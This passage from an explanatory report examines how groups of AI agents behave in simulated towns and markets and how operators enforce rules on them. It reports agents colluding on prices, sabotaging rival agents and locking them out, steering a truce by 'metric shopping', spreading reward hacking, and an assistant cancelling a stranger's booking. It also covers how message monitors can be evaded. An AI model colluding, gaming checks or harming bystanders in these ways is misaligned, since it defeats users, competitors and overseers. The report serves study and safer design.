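The other towns make this doubtful. Grok's residents committed 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's committed 683 in fifteen, which is about 46 a day in both towns, but all of Gemini's residents survived. GPT-5-mini's residents died after committing only two crimes.

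Residents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so physical attacks could not kill them directly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude from the logs that residents appear to have died from lack of energy, not from crime. Some still had credits when they died, so they could have paid to recharge but didn't. The researchers also conclude that crime brought no real advantage. Violence was supposed to raise Influence, but Influence had no effect on anything. Theft did bring in credits, but these didn't help residents that forgot to spend them.

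Results from their rebuilt town support the same conclusion. Of three runs where nothing prevented or punished crime, the one with 33 crimes ended with seven residents alive. The other two had at most four crimes each, and each ended with three or fewer survivors.

Crime may still have hastened some deaths in the original. A burning building stayed closed for four hours, and residents could recharge only at home, so an arsonist could have kept a neighbour who was low on energy from recharging in time. Someone could check the logs for such cases. But an operator who believed the headlines would have put all their effort into stopping violence, when a low-energy alarm might have saved more residents.

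Another widely repeated claim in the blog post was that agents found ways to "circumvent or violate intended guardrails". The only guardrails against crime were sentences in a prompt. Akkil and colleagues report no case of an agent getting past a gate in the world engine.

### Which crime count is right?

Newspapers took their figures from the blog post, which gives 352 crimes for the mixed town. The paper's breakdown by resident gives 237, made up of 158 acts of violence, 24 thefts and 55 fires. The automated judge's raw output gives a third figure, 600, which is higher because the judge also counted failed attempts, suspected lies and passages in which a resident only mentioned a crime. Akkil and colleagues don't use the 600 figure as a measure of crime.

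They don't explain the gap between 352 and 237. An unclear definition may be part of the problem. They say they count successful punches, thefts and arsons, but the one act of violence listed for Kade was an intimidation, so the breakdown includes at least one act that the definition leaves out. The breakdown also lists 28 fires for Flora, while a later description of the same run gives 56, exactly twice as many. Double counting could explain that discrepancy, but it can't have affected every crime, since doubling 237 gives 474, not 352.

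The blog post and the judge's output put the three violent towns in the same order, and the mixed town stays between Gemini and Grok even at 237, so the overall pattern holds. The exact totals are less certain than newspapers made them seem, and *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) still repeated the blog post's figures in November.

Reports of the votes also contain errors. Angelo wrote that the Claude residents cast 332 votes in favour of proposals, but 332 was the total for and against. Akkil and colleagues wrote in their blog post that the Claude town voted more than any other, but in their paper that the mixed town voted most.

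The number of crimes is also a poor measure of damage. Gemini's residents each committed an average of four to five crimes a day for fifteen days, and nobody died. Few human towns could survive that crime rate, so the word "crime" makes the Gemini town sound more desperate than it was.

### One published run per town

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town several times and that each model's town turned out broadly the same way, though the numbers varied. They published one run of each that they considered representative. Hyland-Wood and colleagues count five runs in total, which would be consistent if they mean only the published ones. The released logs cover only the representative runs, so nobody outside the company can see how many others there were, how much they varied or how Akkil and colleagues chose which to publish.

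In the rebuilt town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran one set of rules five times and got between 2 and 123 crimes per run. If the original town varies similarly, a second Grok run might have produced half as many crimes as the first, or several times as many. The absence of crime in the Claude town is harder to explain by chance, particularly if the other runs also had none, as the researchers' description implies.

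The rebuilt town does not independently confirm the original. Emergence AI has not released its world engine, and had not answered a request for it by the time Hyland-Wood and colleagues finished their paper, so they wrote their own from the published prompts and logs. They used a newer Grok model because the old one was no longer available, and they adjusted the rules until their town behaved like the violent original. Its violence therefore shows only that such a town can be built. They also have a product to promote, a system for enforcing rules between agents, but their reading of the original deaths doesn't depend on that product, and anyone can check the reading against the logs.

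With only five towns to compare, some broader conclusions are little more than guesses, and two of them lead to opposite advice. The blog post warns that agent societies tip suddenly into disorder, so an operator who watches and intervenes may be too late. The paper, however, points out that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and suggests that operators could learn to predict from a town's early days how it will turn out.

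On the first day, the automated judge flagged nothing in either the Claude town or the GPT-5-mini town, so an operator watching only for violations would have thought them equally healthy. The Claude town lasted the full fifteen days with everyone alive, while the GPT-5-mini town died out within a week. An operator who also tracked votes would have seen a difference much sooner, since the Claude residents were already passing laws on the first day.

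### Does a crime in a game tell us anything about life outside it?

The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the simulated crimes as real harm caused by an AI system. Yetman suggests that because most of the models broke the town's rules, commercial models might also tend to ignore limits on pornography or on helping people break the law.

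This is a lot to conclude from a punch thrown by a character called Blackbox. The objection is that the models were playing a game. They had a role, a personality and a tool whose description encouraged a vengeful character to use it. On this view, a model that burns down an imaginary library has no more committed arson than a novelist who writes about a fire. Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept this about their own Grok agents, and don't count the crimes as a failure of the model because they were moves in a game.

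The residents' prompt also told them that they were AI agents in Emergence World and named the model that powered them. According to the blog post by Akkil and colleagues, Mira even tested whether its messages on the town billboard could influence the human operators. The agents may have behaved better than usual because they knew people were watching, which would make Claude's clean record less reassuring, or worse because they knew they couldn't hurt anyone real, which would make Gemini's 683 crimes less alarming. The experiment could not separate the two effects.

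Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the view of Emergence World's makers that such a world is the best way to find out how AI can behave in reality. *Огонь, кражи и насилие* (Сатаров, 2026), a Russian summary of that article, cites unnamed experts who warned against treating the results as a forecast of real behaviour. They considered such worlds useful for finding possible failures, but said that firm conclusions require experiments that others can repeat and an explanation of why the behaviour changed. The published runs of Emergence World meet neither condition.

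The game objection has limits, because agents have done similar things when nobody had given them a character to play. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. As with theft in the town, the harmful action served the agent's goal and the software allowed it. The case shows that such behaviour can occur outside a game, but not how often, or whether the agents that steal in a simulated town are the ones most likely to behave this way elsewhere.

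A test can also hurt people who aren't part of it, whatever the agents believe about their situation. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute found that several runs of one model had coordinated and interfered through public code repositories during an evaluation with some safeguards deliberately relaxed. Fortune (2026) reports that the targets were users of the code-sharing site GitHub, and quotes the institute as saying it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

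Even in the real world, one model's behavior is a poor guide to how the next model will behave. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that replayed the same incident with newer Claude models. The newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for the model involved in the incident. A simulated crime rate from spring 2026 may become outdated just as quickly.

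The doubt about games matters much less to someone who runs a virtual world, though, because the agents there will be in a game anyway, with characters to play and tools the operator has chosen. The operator has to limit harm such as a burned library, and Emergence World is direct evidence that this harm can range from no incidents to hundreds under the same written rules. It doesn't show what a different model would do in a different town. To find that out, an operator would need several trial runs of the actual world with the actual model, each long enough to reveal failures such as an agent forgetting to recharge.

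## How can agents that behave well alone cause harm together?

Removing Flora and Mira would probably have stopped most of the crime in Emergence World's mixed town, but other harms happen without any one agent being at fault. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a small example with two models driving simulated cars. One had been trained to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as American drivers do, and the other to the left, as Indian drivers do. Each rule works well in its own country, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Models without this special training failed in 2 of 40.

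Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. *Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, like the two drivers. *Conflict* happens when agents have different goals and reach a result that could have been better for some of them without making the rest worse off. By this definition, the AI fishermen who emptied their lake were in conflict, even if they talked politely. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.

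Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

### Matching a rival's price

Suppose two agents sell the same potion in a virtual town. Each potion costs them 10 credits to make. Every day, a hundred customers each buy one potion from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and nobody pays more than 20 credits. If both sellers charge 20, each sells 50 potions and makes a profit of 500 credits a day.

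A seller that drops its price to 19 gets all hundred customers and earns 900 credits that day. But its rival can see the new price. If the rival starts a price war the next day that pushes both prices down to 11, each seller earns only 50 credits a day from then on. After two days the price cutter has earned 950 credits, compared with 1,000 if it had stayed at 20, and it falls another 450 behind each day after that.

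How much this matters to a seller depends on its patience. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping the price at 20 pays if

500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 900 + 50δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.47. So even a seller that cares only half as much about tomorrow as about today should leave its price alone. The sellers don't need to exchange a promise or a message. Each only has to see the other's price and expect a cut to provoke a response. With five sellers, each gets a fifth of the customers at the high price, so undercutting is more tempting and δ has to be about 0.80.

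*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without being told to collude. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. They saw each other's prices but had no other contact, and their prompts told them to maximise long-run profit without suggesting collusion. Their prices soon settled above the competitive level. The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. When the researchers planted such a sentence in an agent's notes, that agent set a higher price in the next round, so concern about a price war was part of the cause.

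When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a chat whether it would lead a merchant to collude, its answer was no, so asking the model about its intentions would not have revealed its pricing behavior. They repeated the pricing test in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

Sellers can also collude by dividing markets between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two agents decided how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds, again with no way to communicate. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up as the only seller of one good. Neither returned to the market it had left, although doing so would have raised its short-term profit. Buyers gained only about 73% as much as they would have under competition. Some of this division could have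 a cause other than collusion, because each agent could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival, at a cost of 40 instead of 50. But agents also divided the market when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a pricing experiment with larger groups and newer models. Three to eight Claude agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

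Equal prices don't prove collusion, because honest competitors with equal costs would also charge the same. A better test is how far prices stayed above cost, which Anthropic doesn't say. The agents' agreement on minimum prices is much harder to explain innocently. An operator who searched their messages for talk of price-fixing would have found plenty while the private channel was open, but none after it closed.

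### When high prices collapse

These experiments mostly used identical agents, which makes collusion easier. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents one feature at a time, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set the agents' patience by prompting them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
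|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results fit the potion example, except that prices were surprisingly high with three sellers. Sellers have less to lose from a price war when they are impatient or have many rivals. Using models of different sizes didn't prevent high prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

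There is also some evidence from real markets. A study of German petrol stations, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

What agents see also affects whether they keep prices high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they read the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that read summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a plan for choosing among several prices, moved towards the competitive price when they played against copies of themselves. The operator of a virtual market can change how much price history agents see. A warning in the prompt is a weaker measure. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found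 that it lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's study also shows how conflict can arise from harmless instructions. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each had full control of the machine that ran the program, and at first none knew about the others. Each task would have been routine for an agent working alone.

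Each agent soon noticed that something was interfering with its work. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Some disguised what they were doing, and some locked other agents out of the machine.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, each lasting up to four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. In the successful episodes, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They often cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity"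 while it had "behaved badly".

This is good evidence that newer models settle conflicts more often, but the 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace. Anthropic observes that more capable models can also use force more quickly. An operator who has set a limit on harm inside the world also has to count the damage done before the agents settle.

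Some of the truces were also less fair than they looked. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language performed best, and the winner kept the program. In one episode, the Rust agent had already worked out that Rust would probably win, and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up gracefully.

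*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the study, points out that two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for. The program could end up in only one language, so no outcome could have satisfied all three, but the agents made a choice that belonged to the users. An operator who counted truces as successes would have missed this.

The same commentary objects more generally that the researchers gave the agents incompatible tasks and the powers they needed to fight, so the results can't show how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe the case or say how common such cases are.

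The objection is right about the rates. But an operator who puts pirates and merchants in a game gives agents incompatible goals on purpose, and so mainly needs to know how conflicts end. Anthropic's results are only a partial guide to that because each model faced copies of itself. They don't show whether a Mythos 5 agent could reach a truce with an older model that keeps fighting.

### A jammed queue and facts that nobody mentions

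In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote small programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Repeating a request is sensible for one agent, since it takes almost no effort and may get the job through sooner. But when every agent does it, the requests clog the system. The case lies somewhere between miscoordination and conflict, because every agent wanted a working queue but also wanted its own jobs to go through. Almost any system of taking turns would have served all of them better.

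Agents can also fail when they can talk freely and want the same thing. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes four agents that must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels and supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it.

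North Hill looks like the worst choice, but each agent also knows something that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which still has a driveway. No agent can work this out from its own fact alone.

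Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks of this kind. After discussion, the groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once one of them mentioned it, but they went wrong by settling on what everyone already knew without asking what others might know. Larger groups did worse. Giving the discussion a simple structure helped substantially.

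People have the same weakness in a milder form. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%.

Anthropic ran similar tests with groups of four agents and only two options, in 400 episodes per model. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The shared facts pointed to the wrong option, and discussing them made the agents more confident in it.

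The result for Mythos 5 supports the expectation that better models will coordinate better. But simply telling agents to listen to anyone with a surprising fact would be risky, because it would also help liars. In a separate test, Anthropic had an agent choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

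In a self-governing town, a large majority vote is weak evidence that a proposal is good unless the voters first shared what each of them knew.

### Why copies make the same mistake

Groups of people often make better decisions than individuals because their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. But copies of one model have the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. The copies differ only in their prompts, their memories and some randomness in word choice. If their prompts and memories are similar, they will usually do similar things, even when they have many options.

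Anthropic repeatedly saw many agents make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated game where agents could talk and would have gained by cooperating, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other simultaneously.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much this reduces the value of a group. They had small language models bet on the answers to questions, and calculated the correlation ρ between the agents' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the agents always go wrong together. A group of N agents is then worth

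N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten copies of one model, ρ was 0.70, so the group was worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Much of the correlation comes from *preference training*, in which developers reward a model for giving answers that people prefer. This pushes every copy towards the same answer. In one family of models, ρ was 0.56 before this training and 0.80 after it. The questions were about common misconceptions, so the correlation may be lower on other topics.

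Mixing models from different developers reduced ρ to 0.40, but ten agents were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large and accurate or come from the same company.

In a virtual world, using copies of one model affects every safeguard that relies on having many agents. If ten copies approve a law, or review a transaction and find nothing wrong, the operator has learned little more than if one had done it. If a bank's depositors are all copies, they may all decide to withdraw in the same minute.

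A mixed population would help here, because its agents are less likely to all make the same mistake. Differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. But agents with different habits are more likely to misunderstand each other, as the American and Indian drivers showed.

### How one cheat becomes many

In the examples so far, the agents made the same mistakes because they were alike. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. The Emergence World logs were not enough to establish this normative drift, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that Vaid wrote down the design and predictions before running them.

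The agents had to solve programming problems, and automatic tests checked their code. One test in each problem was faulty, so a correct solution always failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to satisfy a test, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass. Such cheating is called *reward hacking*, which means passing a check without doing the work that the check should measure.

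In most experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. The table shows how often agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in different situations.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
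| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. One is that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often mentioned it when explaining their decision. The other is that seeing a cheat shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

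Cheating could also start without an example. In teams whose file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 single agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not receive it.

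Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is less rigorous than those in the table because, beyond the planted cheater, nobody controlled which agents had cheating neighbours. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

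Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In small teams, the effect of a warning depended on its timing: 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the file didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

The habit of cheating carried over to new work, at least for a while. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. Fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, so most of the effect disappeared. This suggests that restarting an agent with a short summary may remove much of a bad habit, though agents in a persistent world usually keep more of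 their past than that.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't predict how often cheating would spread in a virtual town. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Which company's models copy a cheat varies between experiments, so one good result doesn't show that a company's models are safe in general. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to cheat, then showed those models' code to other models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in up to 85% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in up to 17%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 copied it less than 1% of the time. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI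 models were the ones that copied. The two sets of experiments used different model versions and different cheats, so operators should test their own agents in trial runs that include a cheat the agents can see.

When a virtual world's engine carries out an action, it signals that the action is accepted. If an agent finds a loophole that doubles its credits and others can see that it worked, they learn both that the engine allows the trick and how to do it. Declaring the trick illegal afterwards may be too late, as the reversed acceptances in Vaid's table suggest. Hiding the trick from the agents might work better, but Vaid leaves that for future experiments.

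## Which ways of enforcing rules work on AI agents?

An operator can enforce a rule in four main ways. *Instruction* puts the rule in the agents' prompts and relies on them to follow it. *Prevention* makes the forbidden action impossible, usually with a runtime gate. *Deterrence* allows the action but punishes it afterwards, so that breaking the rule is not worthwhile. *Mediation* gives agents a neutral program that completes a deal for both sides, so neither can cheat the other.

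In experiments so far, prevention has worked every time for rules that a program can check, and mediation has worked well for trade. Deterrence worked on agents that wanted profit but failed on one that wanted a fight. Instruction is unreliable, since Emergence World's five towns had the same written laws but their crime counts ranged from zero to 683.

### Why a gate holds, and what it can't decide

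A gate, which blocks a forbidden action in the engine itself, works because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. If the engine refuses every call to the theft tool, the agent can't steal, whether it is greedy, confused or following an instruction that a stranger planted in a message.

A gate can check which tool an agent is calling and how often the agent has called it, but not what the agent intends by a message. Suppose Flora writes to Mira, "Lend me two credits and I'll pay you back tomorrow." If Flora doesn't plan to repay, this is fraud, but an honest request would use the same words, so no check on the message can tell which it is.

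An operator can sometimes get around this by changing the tools. For example, a loan tool could take two credits back from Flora the next day, so the operator would be enforcing a rule about balances instead of one about honesty. But that only works if Flora still has the credits, and a lot of misleading talk doesn't involve a balance that could be checked, such as Kade telling everyone that Anchor's customers are unhappy.

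The operator could also have another AI model read the messages, but this gives a weaker guarantee. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that no filter for meaning can be complete, partly because an attacker can build a forbidden message out of permitted pieces.

Even when a program can recognise harmful actions, the gate has to cover all of them. In one run of the rebuilt town that allowed a limited number of crimes, agents used up the quota for intimidation and then moved on to punching.

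Prevention can also make agents less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues blocked four of their town's 39 tools, but those four existed only for committing crimes, and they did not measure what honest agents lost. They cite tests of a different system, in which an agent with strict limits on what it could do completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the limits.

### Blocking crime in a rebuilt town

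Four preregistered studies by Hyland-Wood and colleagues compare prevention and deterrence most directly. In total, the team ran its rebuilt Emergence World 79 times, for two or three game days each, and every agent used the same Grok model.

All three researchers helped design CoordX, the system that signed and checked the agents' actions, so they have an interest in the outcome. They published the code and data and reported every run, including those that contradicted their predictions. Anchor, whose profile again called for conflict, committed most of the crimes, so the results on punishment are mostly about one agent.

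Blocking crimes in the engine worked in all 20 runs that used it. In eight of them, the engine refused all four crime tools. Agents tried to use the tools 124 times, 109 of those by Anchor, and no crime took place. In the other twelve, the engine allowed crimes up to a fixed limit, and no run exceeded it.

One of the eight crime-free towns still collapsed after seven of its ten residents died from lack of energy, as in the original Grok town. The researchers then added low-energy warnings and an automatic recharge for any agent that ran out of energy but still had credits. After that, all five towns with blocked crime tools survived.

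In three further runs, the agents signed every action, which created a reliable record of who had done what, but nothing in the town used it. These runs had 26 crimes in total, compared with 37 in three runs without signatures. Single runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so this difference is weak evidence that signing reduced crime. The researchers had predicted that signing alone would make no real difference.

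### Punishing an agent that wants a fight

In the deterrence runs, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the engine punished the offender as soon as a report succeeded. In the witness-proof version, the engine randomly accepted true reports at the same rates that police in New South Wales clear up similar crimes (48.6% for intimidation and 30% for a punch). In the record-proof version, a report succeeded whenever the engine found the signed entry for the crime.

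The table gives totals for five runs under each set of rules.

| Response to crime | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, witness proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, record proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Engine refuses crime tools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with punishment than without it, but runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was also a poor test of punishment, because agents could report crimes only at the police station and few went there.

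The researchers therefore reran the two deterrence versions and let agents report from anywhere. Victims and witnesses now reported about a third of crimes. 42% of reports succeeded with witness proof and 92% with record proof, and the few that failed with record proof matched no crime. There were 154 crimes with witness proof and 118 with record proof, which had the lower count in four of the five pairs of runs.

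Punishment did not stop the offenders. The median time from a punishment to the same agent's next crime was one game hour, or one turn. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments. Its profile called for conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Reporting was also dangerous, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. They committed 28 crimes with witness proof and 11 with record proof, while Anchor's count only fell from 126 to 107. But the prompts also differed. Agents were told that a reported crime "may be proven" under witness proof and is "always proven" under record proof. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. The announcement may well have mattered, since one sentence in Rehm's experiments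 changed how most agents voted on their own exile.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a punishment may not change an agent's behaviour if it leaves the prompt unchanged. An operator with an Anchor in its world would do better to rewrite the agent's profile or suspend the agent than to fine it. Suspension stops the agent's crimes while it lasts, whatever the agent's goals are.

### When would crime stop paying?

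An agent that commits crimes for gain should stop when the expected punishment is larger than the gain:

r × q × S > G

Here r is the share of crimes that somebody reports, q the chance that a report succeeds, S the cost of the punishment and G the gain from the crime. In the rebuilt town, an act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay for work, and a successful report cost the offender 210. With r at 0.33, the expected punishment was

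- 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69 with record proof
- 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 with witness proof

so intimidation paid in both cases. The reporting rate at which it would stop paying is

r = G / (q × S)

which is 80 / 210, or about 0.38, with record proof, and 80 / (0.486 × 210), or about 0.78, with witness proof. With a reliable record, the town was close to the break-even point and needed agents to report only slightly more often. With witnesses, they would have had to report almost four crimes in five.

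Witness proof may never be enough to deter punches. A punch also earned 80 points, and only 30% of true reports succeeded. If the punishment was again 210 points, the expected penalty would be 63 points even if every punch were reported, which is less than the punch earned. This is the best argument for using a signed record to help deter offenses.

In theory, a larger fine would have the same effect. At a reporting rate of 0.33, the fine would have to be about 242 with record proof and 499 with witness proof. But all these calculations assume that agents offend for the reward. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs, crime was lower in three of the six pairs of runs and higher in the other three, so the reward probably did not drive Anchor. A large fine also gives agents a stronger reason to file false reports about their rivals.

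### Reports as weapons

A signed record can prove that Anchor intimidated Mira, but not that an advertisement is misleading. Someone has to judge whether a rule about meaning has been broken. The agents are convenient judges because they see what the others do, but they may be competing with the agents they report.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested ways of enforcing rules in three simulated settings. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for votes from simulated users. The rules banned deceptive claims, and any report immediately removed the accused agent. Half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. This training was unrelated to advertising or reporting, and every agent's prompt included an instruction to follow the rules.

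The badly trained agents broke the rules more often and filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. The same happened in a contest between chatbot services. In a shared fishery, however, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes leaves fewer fish for its neighbours, so they had a selfish reason to report the real offenders.

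Having a small language model check each report helped in every case, but an agent could keep filing false reports at no cost. Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable design therefore gave each reporter a weight based on its past reports. With the penalty factor set to 3, for example, the weight is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × f(f + 1) / 2)

where v is the number of reports the checker has upheld and f the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, and the checker investigates once the combined weight of reports against an agent reaches 2/3. One rejected report halves the reporter's weight to 1/3, so it can no longer start an investigation alone. It needs six upheld reports to get back to 2/3, or 18 after two rejections.

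This design ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, but no design was best in all 12. A harsher design, which removed any agent whose report the checker rejected, did best against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

Other experiments suggest that agents shouldn't carry out the punishment themselves either. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Gemini agents punished others so often that they ran down their own resources, while Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher. It also describes an experiment in which agents told to be bold and vengeful sometimes punished those who had punished cheating. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that some small models punished generous contributors to a common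 pool more than selfish ones, which makes generosity a bad strategy.

### A regulator that reduced collusion

Deterrence has worked well in at least one experiment. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) added an automatic regulator to the two-company market in which Lin and colleagues had seen agents divide goods between them. The regulator's rules were public. After each round, a program checked each company's market share and how far it had specialised in one good. Signs of collusion led to a warning, then to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and as a last resort to suspension. A company that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines.

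The researchers tested three models, each against a copy of itself and against the others, in 90 runs under each set of rules. Severe market division appeared in 50% of runs with no rules, in 44.4% when the prompt forbade collusion, and in 5.6% with the regulator. Two GPT-5 Mini agents playing each other colluded more with the written ban than without it. These results are some of the best evidence that instructions are a weak way to enforce a rule when breaking it is profitable.

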